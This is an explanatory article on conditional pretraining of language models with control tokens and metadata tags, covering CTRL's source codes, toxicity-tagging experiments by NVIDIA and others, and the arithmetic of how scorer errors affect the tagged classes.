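# Conditional pretraining with control tokens and metadata tags

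## How a tag changes what a language model learns

In conditional pretraining, each text or part of a text in a language model's training data carries a tag that marks some attribute of it, such as the website it came from or a classifier's label that it is toxic. The model learns from all of the text, including the bad parts, and also learns which kind of text goes with which tag. A user who wants clean text puts the tag for it before the prompt, and the model continues with text of that kind. Developers have used the method since 2019 to control style, to help models learn more from a fixed amount of data and to keep them from writing abuse.

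A language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are the units of text the network reads and writes. A common word is usually one token, a rarer word is split into several, and punctuation marks are tokens too. The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. The model in *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) had a vocabulary of roughly 250,000 tokens, about four times the usual size at the time.

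Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage of training. The developer trains the network on billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from web pages, adjusting its parameters to give a higher probability to the tokens that came next. A shorter stage, post-training, then turns the network into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some of them. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticize current practice for leaving alignment and control to the final 1% of training tokens or to interventions after training. Conditional pretraining moves part of that work into the earlier 99% of tokens.

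### Why a model learns the bad parts too

The chain rule of probability breaks the probability of a text x into a product of next-token predictions:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the i-th token and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. A network that predicts next tokens well has therefore learned $p(x)$, the distribution of texts in its corpus. Standard pretraining uses the maximum likelihood objective, which minimises the sum of $-\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ over all tokens. A token that the network gave a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to this loss, while one it gave 1% adds 4.6.

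The loss has no term for whether a text is true, decent or legal. An insult counts as much as a line from a cookery book, so a model that fitted its corpus perfectly would write insults as often as the corpus contains them. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label three million pages from three widely used web collections. It rated 4.1% of pages in Common Crawl toxic, 2.1% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb, although C4 and FineWeb had already gone through keyword filters for hate and sex. "Toxic" here includes health disinformation, instructions for fraud and pages that romanticise suicide, as well as rude language.

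To see what models do with such material, the same researchers cut 10,376 openings from web pages, each at the point where a harmful continuation seemed most likely, and had six pretrained models without post-training complete them. Overall, 26.7% of the results were toxic. The grader judged each opening together with its continuation, so this figure includes results whose openings were already toxic. Among the openings that the grader had rated safe, 9.6% ended as toxic text. This rate does not represent ordinary use, because the researchers chose openings that seemed likely to lead to harm, but it shows that models can turn a safe opening into a toxic text.

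### Leave it in, filter it, or tag it

A developer who finds undesirable text in the corpus can leave it there and rely on post-training to keep the model from imitating it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, doubt that this is enough, because large models resist forgetting their training data, and the larger the model, the more it resists.

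In filtering, the developer scores every document with a classifier, a reward model or a simple rule, and drops those below a threshold before training. The training objective stays the same but applies to less data. Korbak and colleagues collect objections from earlier work that filtering out everything undesirable reduces capability, and that a narrower corpus can make a model less robust and even amplify social biases. Scorers also remove documents worth keeping. Most of the false alarms that Mendu and colleagues found in their classifier, HarmFormer, were pages that merely report a hateful statement or a violent incident, which a model presumably ought to know about.

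Tagging keeps everything. The scorer's verdict, or some fact about the text such as its web address, goes into the training data next to the text. In Keskar and colleagues' notation the model now learns p(x | c), the distribution of texts given the tag c:

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

The loss is again the sum of −log p over the tokens, except that every prediction has the tag c as an additional input. This includes the first token, which a standard model predicts without any context.

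### The guess that a tag replaces

What c adds becomes clear once one asks how an untagged model copes without it. Web text is a mixture of classes, and what comes next depends on the class. Since nobody tells the untagged model which class it is in, its prediction has to average over them:

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{c} p(\text{next} \mid \text{context}, c)\; p(c \mid \text{context})$$

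The last factor, p(c | context), is the probability the model assigns to class c given the context. The equation follows from the rules of probability, so it holds whether or not the network computes this probability explicitly.

A language model trained without tags has to infer from the context which source a text comes from, so its belief about the source "belongs to whoever writes the context", as Castillo and colleagues put it. They illustrate this with a corpus made of Wikipedia and Reddit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Reddit supplies 10% of the text, and that a given insult is the next token with probability 2% on Reddit and 0.01% on Wikipedia. With no context, the untagged model gives the insult a probability of 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.01%, or about 0.21%. Now the user writes two sentences, each ten times likelier on Reddit than on Wikipedia. By Bayes' rule, each sentence multiplies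 the odds of Reddit by ten, from 1:9 to 100:9 in total. The model's probability that the text is from Reddit rises from 10% to 92%, and the probability of the insult rises to about 1.8%, almost nine times what it was, though the user never asked for an insult.

Supplying the tag c removes that factor. With "Wikipedia" as the tag, the model predicts from p(next | context, Wikipedia), and in this toy corpus the probability of the insult stays at 0.01% however the user writes.

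In real text, a tag's effect also depends on the context. A Wikipedia article may quote a Reddit thread, for example, and the right continuation is then more of the thread, even under a Wikipedia tag. Training also includes few cases where tag and context disagree, because the tag normally describes the text that follows it. A clean tag rarely precedes abusive text, so the model's behaviour on that combination depends on how it happens to generalise. This is one reason why a prompt that pushes strongly against a tag can override it.

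Castillo and colleagues use entropy, the lowest average loss any model could reach, to describe how strongly training pushes a model to use a tag. On the next stretch of text y, an untagged model's loss can get no lower than H(y | context), while a tagged model's can reach H(y | context, c), where c is the tag. The difference is the conditional mutual information I(y; c | context), which is how much the tag reveals about y beyond what the context already reveals. If the context gives away the class, the tag doesn't lower the loss, so training doesn't push the model to use it.

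A tag with only two values can reduce the loss by at most log 2, or 0.69, over the whole stretch of text. Spread over 128 tokens, that is about 0.005 per token. The 1.6-billion-parameter standard model used as a baseline in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) has a loss of roughly 2.6 per token, so the reduction is about a fifth of one percent. A difference this small is easy to miss in a training curve, which may help explain why *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) remarks that adding metadata does not lower the pretraining loss. Even a small reduction per token can still have a large effect on which class of text the model generates.

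A model that is always given the class gets less practice at inferring it. In that study's experiments on artificial languages, models trained with metadata were worse than models trained without it at inferring the hidden class from a short prompt, and about equally good when the prompt was long.

### Kinds of tag

A control token is a new vocabulary symbol that does not occur in ordinary text, so the model learns its meaning only from the text that follows it in training. Korbak and colleagues used two, a "good" one and a "bad" one. A metadata prefix consists of ordinary words. Gao and colleagues put a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" before each document. Because the prefix uses the same tokens as other text, the model can infer something from an address it has never seen. This lets developers use an open-ended set of tags, rather than the fixed list that control tokens provide. CTRL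 combined elements of both approaches. Every training sequence began with a domain code, and sequences from one part of the corpus also had the page's web address at the start.

Tags also differ in how much text they cover. Gao and colleagues tag whole documents, which suits an attribute like the source, since a page has only one. Toxicity, however, can vary within a document. If a forum thread has one toxic sentence among fifty harmless ones, a single tag for the thread mislabels either the one or the fifty. Korbak and colleagues therefore tagged every sentence (or every line of computer code) and found that this worked much better than coarser tagging. It also gives the model tagged examples of good text following bad text within the same document. Castillo and colleagues tag segments of 128 tokens and keep the tags out of the text stream.

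Developers must also choose whether the model learns to predict the tag. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) separates the two roles of every training token, as a target to predict and as context for later predictions, and finds that tokens well suited to one role can be poorly suited to the other. A tag is included to serve as context. If the developer also leaves it in the loss, the model learns the joint distribution of tag and text, p(c, x) = p(c) p(x | c), and can generate tags itself. Korbak and colleagues left their tags in the loss. Their model could have produced a "bad" token halfway through a text and continued with text of that kind, so they set that token's probability to zero during generation.

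Masking the tag means leaving its tokens out of the loss, so the model reads them but is not trained to predict them. Gao and colleagues mask the tag because training on it slightly hurt results in preliminary experiments. According to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), each training text for StepFun's large open model began with a readable string giving its content type, language, domain and source. The developers included this string in the loss for about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, then masked it. They hypothesized that the model had by then learned to use the metadata, so the rest of training could focus on the text itself, but they report no comparison with a run that masked from the start.

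A model trained only on tagged text does worse when the tag is missing, so most recipes include some untagged text. Korbak and colleagues left 1% of sentences untagged, and Gao and colleagues dropped the tags for the last 10% of training, a phase they call cooldown.

### How clean is the "good" class?

If a developer does all of this well and a scorer assigns the tags, we can calculate how clean the text generated under the desirable tag will be with simple arithmetic.

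Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 segments, 20,000 of them (2%) toxic, and a scorer catches 90% of the toxic segments but wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. The 2,000 toxic segments it misses are tagged "good" for training, along with the 931,000 clean segments it doesn't flag. The "good" class then has 933,000 segments, of which 0.21% are toxic, compared with 2% of the whole corpus.

An ideal model, one that has learned p(x | good) exactly, will write toxic segments 0.21% of the time. More training does not help, because for this model the 2,000 missed segments are part of what "good" means. In general, if a share π of the corpus is toxic, the scorer catches a share r of it and wrongly flags a share f of the clean text, the toxic share of the "good" class is

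$$\frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

This fraction depends mostly on misses. With no false alarms, it would be 0.20% in the example instead of 0.21%. A developer who cares only about the "good" class can therefore tolerate a scorer that raises many false alarms. They do more harm under filtering, where each one removes text from training. With tags, that text goes into the "bad" class instead, which matters to anyone who deliberately asks for that class.

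The table below shows how two real scorers compare with one that catches 90%. Mendu and colleagues tested their own scorer and Google's Perspective API on a public set of 522 toxic and 1,158 harmless short texts. The false-alarm rates are calculated from their published precision and recall, and the last two columns apply the formula to each scorer for the 2% corpus and for Common Crawl's 4.1%.

| Scorer | Toxic text caught | Clean text wrongly flagged | Toxic share of "good", 2% corpus | Toxic share of "good", 4.1% corpus |
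|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 5% | 0.21% | 0.45% |
| HarmFormer | 84% | 21% | 0.41% | 0.86% |
| Perspective API | 55% | 5% | 0.96% | 1.99% |

These figures are rough because moderation test sets contain many borderline cases, so false alarms should be rarer on ordinary web text, and because the 4.1% refers to whole pages. Still, a scorer that misses nearly half of the toxic text only about halves the toxic share, which is a small benefit for the work of tagging a whole corpus.

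The miss rate also varies by type of harm, which the average doesn't show. On a test set of web pages labelled by GPT-4o, HarmFormer caught 88% of toxic sexual content but only 44% of hate and violence. If its labels were used as tags, more than half of the hateful or violent pages would be tagged "good", and the model would learn to write such pages when given that tag.

An evaluation can easily overlook tagging errors if it uses the same scorer that assigned the tags. Korbak and colleagues measured their models' output this way. If a scorer misses some kind of bad text, that text enters training tagged as "good", and the scorer also passes it as clean when the model reproduces it.

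## CTRL: tags that name the source of a text (2019)

A developer can avoid a scorer's mistakes by tagging each text with a fact that needs no scorer, such as the text's source. The software company Salesforce did this with CTRL, a model of 1.63 billion parameters that it trained for about two weeks and released in September 2019. CTRL's tags, which Keskar and colleagues call control codes, name the part of the corpus that a text belongs to, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. Salesforce's announcement, *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, presented CTRL as the largest language model yet released to the public.

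### Precursors

Researchers had already trained models to write text with specified properties. Ficler and Goldberg (2017), in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, collected about a million film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, split them into 2.8 million sentences and labelled each sentence with six properties: its length, its theme (such as plot or acting), the reviewer's score, whether the reviewer was a professional critic, whether the sentence used "I" or "my", and whether it used many adjectives. Their network received the six values as extra input at every token.

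Ficler and Goldberg measured the result by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Correct labels lowered it from 24.4, the score without labels, to 23.3. Giving the model the opposite value for one property raised perplexity to 27.5 for personal voice but only to 24.3 for sentiment. The sentiment labels were probably the weakest of the six, because each sentence got the score of its whole review, even if the sentence was neutral or disagreed with the rest.

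They also compared tagging with something close to filtering, by training separate models on only the sentences that had the requested properties. With one or two properties, the separate model sometimes did better. As they added properties, fewer sentences matched, and the single model trained on all the data with labels did better.

In May 2019, *Defending Against Neural Fake News* presented Grover, a closer relative of CTRL. Grover was trained on news articles together with their web domain, date, authors and headline, and could generate any of these fields from the others. It covered only news, whereas Keskar and colleagues applied the idea to a general corpus.

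### What the codes look like

CTRL's 140 GB of training text included Wikipedia in four languages, books from Project Gutenberg, news, Amazon reviews, posts from 45 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), translated documents of the European Parliament and the UN, and OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Keskar and colleagues cut all this into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and began each one with its domain code, so even a sequence from the middle of a novel started with "Books". Because every training sequence had a code, CTRL's users always have to choose one.

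Further codes could follow the domain code:

| Kind of code | Examples | Text behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Wikipedia, Books, Reviews | English Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews |
| Subreddit | Horror, Legal, Diet | r/nosleep, r/legaladvice, r/keto |
| Detail within a domain | "Rating:" and a number from 1.0 to 5.0 after Reviews; "Title:" or "Text:" after a subreddit code | the reviewer's score; the two parts of a Reddit post |
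| Web address | a full or partial address after Links | the OpenWebText page at that address |
| Task | Questions, Translation | question-and-answer pairs, parallel sentences in two languages |

The domain code appeared in every sequence, but the other codes appeared only where they belonged, often at the start of a document. A page long enough to fill several sequences presumably had its address only in the first.

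Salesforce's CTRL uses a little over 50 codes. By the entropy argument above, they can lower the total loss on a sequence by at most about log 50, or 3.9 nats, mostly in the first few tokens. The codes should therefore matter most after very short prompts, and the examples Keskar and colleagues give do have very short prompts.

### One prompt under several codes

After the prompt "A knife", the Horror code produces a first-person story that begins "A knife handle pulled through the open hole in the front". The Reviews code produces "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well", followed by a rating of 4.0. The prompt "My neighbor is" produces a complaint about a jerk next door under Relationships, and text about a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool under Legal. With no prompt, Reviews with a rating of 5.0 produces praise for a hair product, and a rating of 1.0 produces an angry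 note about a flimsy case.

Some combinations of control code and prompt worked although the training data had no examples of them. After the Politics code and a title in French, CTRL wrote a French post about American immigration policy. When Keskar and colleagues followed the Diet code with the English-and-German pattern of the translation data, the model wrote a series of sentences about weight loss, each with its German translation.

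Web addresses allowed the finest control, because CTRL could write text to match even an address that had never existed. Keskar and colleagues invented a CNN address that contained a date and the words "us-president-meets-british-pm". CTRL wrote an article about George W. Bush and Tony Blair when the year was 2007, Barack Obama and David Cameron when it was 2014, and Donald Trump and Theresa May when it was 2018.

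The generated articles name the right president each time but get other facts wrong. The first, whose address is dated September 2007, has Blair as prime minister almost three months after he left office. The 2018 article has Trump and May meeting for the first time, though they had met in January 2017. The date steers the model towards text from roughly that period, but the method does not check the result against events. Gao and colleagues later used web addresses to make pretraining more efficient.

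Keskar and colleagues picked all of these examples. They did not measure how often a code has its intended effect, so the numbers come from other groups that tested the released model.

### Working backwards from text to source

An untagged model has to guess which class a text belongs to, and nobody can easily read that guess off the network. With CTRL one can calculate it, using Bayes' rule:

$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\,p(c)$$

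CTRL can rank the possible sources of a sentence, which Keskar and colleagues call source attribution. For a sentence x and a domain code c, p(x | c) is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the sentence's tokens when the sentence follows the code. Multiplying p(x | c) by p(c), the prior probability of that source, gives the score used to rank each source.

The user has to supply the prior. Keskar and colleagues gave every code the same prior, because they found that using each source's share of the corpus favoured the largest sources too heavily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the corpus has 1,000 times as much general web text as text from the keto diet forum, and that a sentence about carbohydrates is 50 times more likely under the forum's code. Priors in proportion to size make the web the more likely source by 20 to 1, while equal priors favour the forum by 50 to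 1. Priors in proportion to size give the most likely origin of a sentence drawn at random from the corpus, and equal priors give the source whose way of writing the sentence fits best.

The rankings are plausible in easy cases. For the opening of Shakespeare's first sonnet, Project Gutenberg came first. For "Carbs are your enemy when you want to get lean", the top three were forums about fitness, weight loss and the keto diet. On disputed claims the results were much less stable:

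| Sentence | Most likely sources, in order |
|---|---|
| "Global warming is a lie." | r/unpopularopinion, r/conspiracy, r/science |
| The same without the full stop | r/eli5, r/science, r/unpopularopinion |
| "Global warming is a real phenomenon." | OpenWebText, r/changemyview, r/science |
| The same without the full stop | r/eli5, r/science, r/changemyview |

The full stop is one more token, so adding it only multiplies each source's score by the probability that the sentence ends there in that source. Salesforce also explains the change this way, saying that the full stop turns an opening that may continue into a complete statement. On r/eli5, where people ask for simple explanations, "Global warming is a lie" would often be the start of something longer. This difference was enough to replace r/eli5 with r/conspiracy in the top three.

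The science forum ranks in the top three for both the claim and its denial. Keskar and colleagues expected this, since people argue about opposite claims in the same places, and they warn against treating the ranking as a measure of truth. The method also cannot find the document a sentence came from, and it can identify only sources that have a control code.

### Codes fixed before training

Adding a new control code to CTRL requires further training. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) made this their main objection to CTRL in *Plug and Play Language Models*. Their alternative, PPLM, steers a trained language model as it generates text, without changing its weights. Before choosing each token, PPLM calculates and applies a small change to the network's internal activations that makes words from a chosen list more probable. A new topic requires only a new list of words.

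The PPLM paper tested seven topics but compared PPLM with CTRL on only five, because no matching CTRL code was found for the military or space. Legal, Politics and Science had obvious matches, while the Technologies code stood in for computers and the Christianity code for religion.

On those five topics, human raters judged 50% of CTRL's texts to be on topic, against 56% of PPLM's. CTRL's figure ranged from 100% for religion to 25% for legal matters. The raters found the two systems equally fluent (3.63 and 3.61 on a scale to 5). For positive or negative sentiment, CTRL with the Reviews code and a rating scored 77%, against PPLM's 70%. None of these gaps means much, because the comparison used only 20 CTRL texts per topic and 30 for sentiment. It also favoured PPLM, which generated several texts for each prompt and kept the best, while CTRL generated one.

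So CTRL was competitive where it had a suitable code, but it lacked codes for two topics. Dathathri and colleagues may have overstated this gap, since they did not try invented web addresses, which might have covered those topics. PPLM is flexible but slow. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) reports that it took 14 seconds per text, compared with 0.2 seconds for the same model without steering.

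### A source code carries no verdict

Keskar and colleagues write that CTRL does not distinguish good associations in its data from bad ones. A code leads the model to write text like what people wrote in the source it names. *BOLD* (2021) shows how much this matters. It is a set of sentence openings about people, taken from Wikipedia, that researchers use to measure bias. CTRL completed them under the Wikipedia code and two subreddit codes, Opinion (r/changemyview) and Thought (r/showerthoughts), and a classifier rated the attitude of each text towards the person.

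For openings about African Americans, the negative share was 25% under the Wikipedia code, 34% under Opinion and 32% under Thought. For European Americans it was almost the same, at 25%, 33% and 32%. The code therefore changed how negative the text was overall, with hardly any difference between the groups. Sentences from Wikipedia itself were negative in only 14% and 13% of cases respectively, so text under the Wikipedia code was negative nearly twice as often.

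Gehman and colleagues compared CTRL's Wikipedia and Links codes. Their prompts were the first halves of about 100,000 sentences from web pages, averaging 12 tokens, and they generated 25 continuations for each. Without a prompt, the Wikipedia code produced clearly less toxic text than the Links code. With harmless prompts, the difference was small, as at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic for 50% of prompts with the Links code and 44% with the Wikipedia code.

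Gehman and colleagues found this surprising because they mistakenly took the Wikipedia version to have been "trained on just Wikipedia". Both versions are the same network, trained on the whole corpus, and only the code in front differs. The result is therefore expected, since a prompt of ordinary web text works against the Wikipedia code.

The same researchers also tested tags that rate a text instead of naming its source. They put a "toxic" or "nontoxic" token before each of about 150,000 documents and continued training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on them. With the "nontoxic" token in front, the share of harmless openings that led to a toxic continuation fell only from 48% to 44%. Further training on non-toxic documents alone brought it down to 23%. Filtering worked far better in this setting, but this was a weak test of tagging because GPT-2 had already finished its standard pretraining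 without tags.

### Releasing the model with its codes

Salesforce published the full model with all its control codes. It borrowed its argument for doing so from computer security, where researchers need access to dangerous tools to build defences against them. Before the release, its team worked through misuse scenarios and asked outside experts for a review, including people at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops guidance on the responsible use of AI.

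The code's BSD-3 licence allows almost any use. Salesforce also asks people not to use the software to promote or profit from violence, hate, environmental destruction or the abuse of human rights, and to write in to say what they are using it for. Keskar and colleagues concede that their code of conduct has no legal force. The model does not restrict which control codes people use, so a user can request the style of r/conspiracy as easily as that of Wikipedia. CTRL was released to give users this control, but it becomes a problem when a control code stands for text that the developer does not want anyone to request.

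### LAION's free-form tags

Writing tags in ordinary words is one way around a fixed list. Lee and Hsiang (2020), in *PatentTransformer-2*, had partly done this by using a patent's own title, abstract and claims as the context for generating its other parts. In May 2023 Rallio, a contributor to LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, proposed doing it for web text of every kind. Rallio (2023), in *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, describes tuning a version of the 20-billion-parameter model FLAN-UL2 to read about 2,000 words of a document and write a list of topic tags and a short synopsis. For a news article about LAION, the tags included "open source" and "open letter". Users of models trained on the tagged text write their own tags and synopsis in the same format, on any subject.

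A synopsis also contains much more information about a text than one of 50 codes, so a model gains more by using it. But a large model has to process the whole corpus to produce the tags, and any mistakes it makes go into the training data.

LAION released three models, all with "alpha" in their names. Rallio made them by training finished open models further on tagged text, so despite the note's title, none had tags from the start of pretraining. The 3- and 7-billion-parameter models were trained on about two million examples and the 20-billion one on 600,000. The evidence for control is what Rallio calls a toy example, in which the choice of tags makes a chatbot helpful or very unhelpful. Neither the note nor the model card, Hugging Face's *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, reports how often the generated text matches its tags, and the card warns that the models can still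 produce undesirable content.

Rallio planned to convert very large datasets to this format and to build reward models that would check whether a text fits its tags. Neither seems to have happened. A year later, LAION's list of posts, *Notes*, had no follow-up, and no later paper or version of the models appears to exist.

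## Toxicity tags in NVIDIA's experiments and in PaLM 2 (2023)

CTRL's codes identify a text's source, and users must judge the text themselves. In 2023, researchers at NVIDIA and Google used tags that labelled toxicity directly. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) at NVIDIA trained a series of models from scratch on data in which some of the text had toxicity tags. Google added toxicity tokens to a small fraction of the pretraining data for PaLM 2, the language model it released in May 2023.

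### A score or a sentence

The NVIDIA team scored toxicity with Google's Perspective API, which rates a text from 0 to 1. They split their corpus of 339 billion tokens, mostly web pages from Common Crawl, into segments of 2,000 tokens and scored each one separately, because a long document's score is a poor guide to the toxicity of its parts. One document in their appendix scored 0.09 as a whole, while its pieces of 2,000 characters averaged 0.21.

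The team counted segments scoring 0.5 or more (about 4%) as toxic and those scoring below 0.1 (35%) as non-toxic. The remaining 61% got no tag.

The team tried two metadata prefixes. MEDA, short for metadata, puts "toxicity: 0.5" before a toxic segment and "toxicity: 0.1" before a non-toxic one. These are the only two values, so a segment that scored 0.8 also gets "0.5". INST, short for instruction, instead uses a sentence picked at random from three for each class. One is "This is a non-toxic post. Post:", and another is an instruction to complete the text "in a respectable manner".

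The team tagged only some of the eligible segments so that the models would also handle untagged text. Of these segments, it tagged 90% of the toxic ones under both schemes, and 50% of the non-toxic ones under MEDA and 90% under INST. Overall, about 21% of the corpus carried a tag under MEDA and 35% under INST.

The wide gap between the two thresholds also keeps some toxic segments with mistakenly low scores out of the "non-toxic" class. A toxic segment that scores 0.3 gets no tag, because only segments that score below 0.1 are tagged "non-toxic".

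### How much toxicity fell

Prabhumoye and colleagues trained models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 96 million and on 150 million segments (192 billion and 300 billion tokens). They later added models with 8.3 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained standard models and models on filtered data, in which non-toxic segments replaced every segment that scored 0.5 or more for toxicity.

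They measured toxicity with the sentence openings that Gehman and colleagues collected. The figures below give the share of openings for which Perspective rated at least one of 25 short continuations toxic. "Off" means the prompt had no tag, and "on" means it began with the non-toxic tag.

| Model and training segments | Standard | Filtered | MEDA, off | MEDA, on | INST, off | INST, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
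| 357M, 96 million | 36% | 29% | 31% | 18% | 33% | 15% |
| 357M, 150 million | 35% | 30% | 31% | 17% | 33% | 14% |
| 1.3B, 96 million | 37% | 30% | 33% | 16% | 34% | 15% |
| 1.3B, 150 million | 37% | 31% | 34% | 16% | 34% | 14% |
| 8.3B, 150 million | 35% | 28% | – | – | 30% | 11% |

The 61% reduction the team reports for INST is the average over the first four rows, and MEDA's average is 54%. The largest model had the largest reduction, 69.5%, but one opening in nine still led to a toxic text within 25 attempts.

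Tagging worked far better in NVIDIA's experiments than in Gehman and colleagues' test on GPT-2. This was probably in large part because the NVIDIA models were trained with the tags from the start, on billions of tokens, although the two tests also used different models and prompts.

Without the tag, the tagged models lost their advantage. They were only 5% to 13% less toxic than the standard model, and the filtered model was less toxic than they were in every comparison. A developer who can't be sure that the tag will always be present would do better to filter the training data.

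In one example from the NVIDIA team, the prompt describes a woman whose "quest for 'facts'" includes an assertion about all African-Americans. The standard model continues that they "are lazy" and should live in public housing. With INST's non-toxic sentence, the woman instead asserts that those in Philadelphia "have been treated as equals when it comes to voting rights". This text is inoffensive but fits the context worse, since the quotation marks around "facts" suggest that the writer is reporting something objectionable. Perspective scores the wording, so a tag based on its scores also steers the model away from quoting a bigot to criticise her.

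### Does a sentence work better than a number?

Instructions could be expected to work better than numeric scores because the corpus is full of words like "respectable", used in their ordinary sense. A model can therefore have some idea of what an instruction means before it has seen many tagged segments, whereas it has to learn the meaning of "0.1" after "toxicity:" almost entirely from those segments. Using three wordings for each class may also keep the model from relying on one exact string. Prabhumoye and colleagues suggest that instructions in pretraining could generalise in the same way as instruction tuning, which helps models follow instructions for tasks they have not seen.

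INST's 61% against MEDA's 54% looks like confirmation, but INST had tags on nearly twice as many non-toxic segments. The team also trained versions of both at other shares, and for the smallest model with 96 million segments these allow a fair comparison. The table gives the reduction in toxicity relative to the standard model:

| Share of non-toxic segments with a tag | MEDA (number) | INST (sentence) |
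|---|---|---|
| 11% | 43.5% | 36.8% |
| 50% | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| 90% | 59.9% | 59.3% |

When the same share of the training data is tagged, neither format is consistently better, and the number of tags matters much more than their wording. Prabhumoye and colleagues kept MEDA at 50% because the 90% version did worse on average across all their tasks, mainly in bias detection, so their headline comparison varies both the format and the share of tagged data. Testing directly whether the meaning of the words helps would require a third model tagged with a meaningless sentence, which they did not train.

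NVIDIA's researchers also tested a prefix that gave Perspective's score to two decimal places. It reduced toxicity by only 7%, against 36% for the two-value version, though their table lists 50% for what appears to be the same two-value model. An exact score contains more information, but it spreads the text over up to a hundred tags, and the model has to learn that 0.03 and 0.04 mean almost the same thing.

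### Filtering, benchmarks and bias detection

Filtering looks weak in these results partly because the filter was mild. When the team lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, which removed 8% of the segments instead of 4%, the reduction in toxicity rose from 18.5% to 30.8%. At 0.35 it was 36.8%. They went no lower because they would have struggled to find enough clean segments to replace the ones removed.

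A filter as strict as the non-toxic tag would keep only segments with toxicity scores below 0.1, about a third of the corpus. The best argument for tagging in the NVIDIA results is that the model learns from the whole corpus, and the user can still ask for text like the least toxic third.

Tagged training changed average accuracy on five benchmarks of language understanding and common sense by less than 1%. The team ran these benchmarks without tags, so the results don't measure accuracy when the tag is in use. The only test of that was a writing task, E2E, where the tag did not lower the score. DExperts, a method that steers a finished model with two smaller ones, cut toxicity by 69.5%, compared with 63.5% for a comparable INST model, but it lowered benchmark accuracy by 15%, compared with 1.3% for INST.

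The bias results measure how well a model recognises biased text, not how biased its own writing is. After reading 32 labelled examples, the models judged whether other texts were offensive, lewd, intentionally insulting or aimed at a group. INST improved the average AUC by 1.3%. AUC is the percentage chance that the model ranks a random offensive text above a random inoffensive one, so guessing scores 50. The standard models scored between 50 and 54, barely better than guessing, so a 1.3% gain means very little.

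Only the 8.3-billion-parameter models are informative about bias detection. The standard model scored 54.7, the INST model 61.7 and the filtered model 61.0. Filtering helped almost as much as tagging, although Prabhumoye and colleagues had argued that it would especially hurt a model's ability to detect bias. They did see an 8% loss when they dropped toxic documents without replacing them, but that was with a 357-million-parameter model, and models of that size scored close to chance.

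### A weaker result in 2025

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained their own versions of MEDA and INST with Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They used 3,000 prompts from Gehman and colleagues' set and 3,000 from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about 13 minority groups. They scored the output with Perspective, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

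| Model | ToxiGen | Gehman and colleagues' prompts | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Standard, with a written request for respectful text | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| MEDA | 22.0 | 28.3 | 2.71 |
| INST | 19.0 | 30.1 | 2.73 |

On ToxiGen, the tags worked much better than the written request, so training on them has a benefit that prompting alone does not. INST did almost nothing on the prompts where NVIDIA had found its large reductions. The loss figures also differ, since an increase of 0.13 per token raises perplexity by about 14%, while Prabhumoye and colleagues reported an increase of less than 1% for INST.

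This was only a loose replication. Li and colleagues describe tagging every sentence and describe MEDA as using Perspective's actual score, the variant that had done badly at NVIDIA. They also trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens, roughly a tenth of NVIDIA's amount, and their base corpus was the already filtered C4, which probably had few toxic examples to tag. The disagreement still suggests that the 61% depends on details of the method.

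Li and colleagues' main experiment supports one assumption behind tagging, that a model benefits from training on toxic text. They mixed posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, into the training data and trained simple classifiers on the model's activations to tell toxic from harmless statements. These classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate for the model trained with 4chan posts. That model generated more toxic text by default, but it was easier to correct by shifting its activations during generation. With 10% 4chan text and a weak shift, it scored 16.3 on ToxiGen and 20.1 on the other prompts, at a loss of 2.65, better than either kind of tag on all three measures.

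### Tagging a small part of the corpus

PaLM 2 had toxicity tokens on only a small fraction of its pretraining data, and the NVIDIA experiments suggest that tagging a small fraction can be enough to reduce toxicity. In the version of INST that tagged 11% of the non-toxic segments, about 7.5% of the corpus had a tag of either kind. Toxicity fell by 37% and 27% in the two 357-million-parameter models, and by 60% and 51% in the two 1.3-billion ones. Tagging 90% raised the reduction to about 60% for the small models and 63% for the larger ones, so the larger models got most of the benefit from far fewer tags. This is suggestive at best, because the experiments covered only two model sizes, apparently with one training run for each setting.

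Sparse tagging also keeps untagged text the normal case. *StarCoder* (2023) describes the same precaution in a code model. Its developers could put three tags before a code file: the repository name, the file name and the number of stars users had given the repository. They included each tag independently with a probability of 20%. About half of the files (0.8³, or 51%) therefore had no tags, and the model could work without them. The star count is a rough quality tag that needs no classifier.

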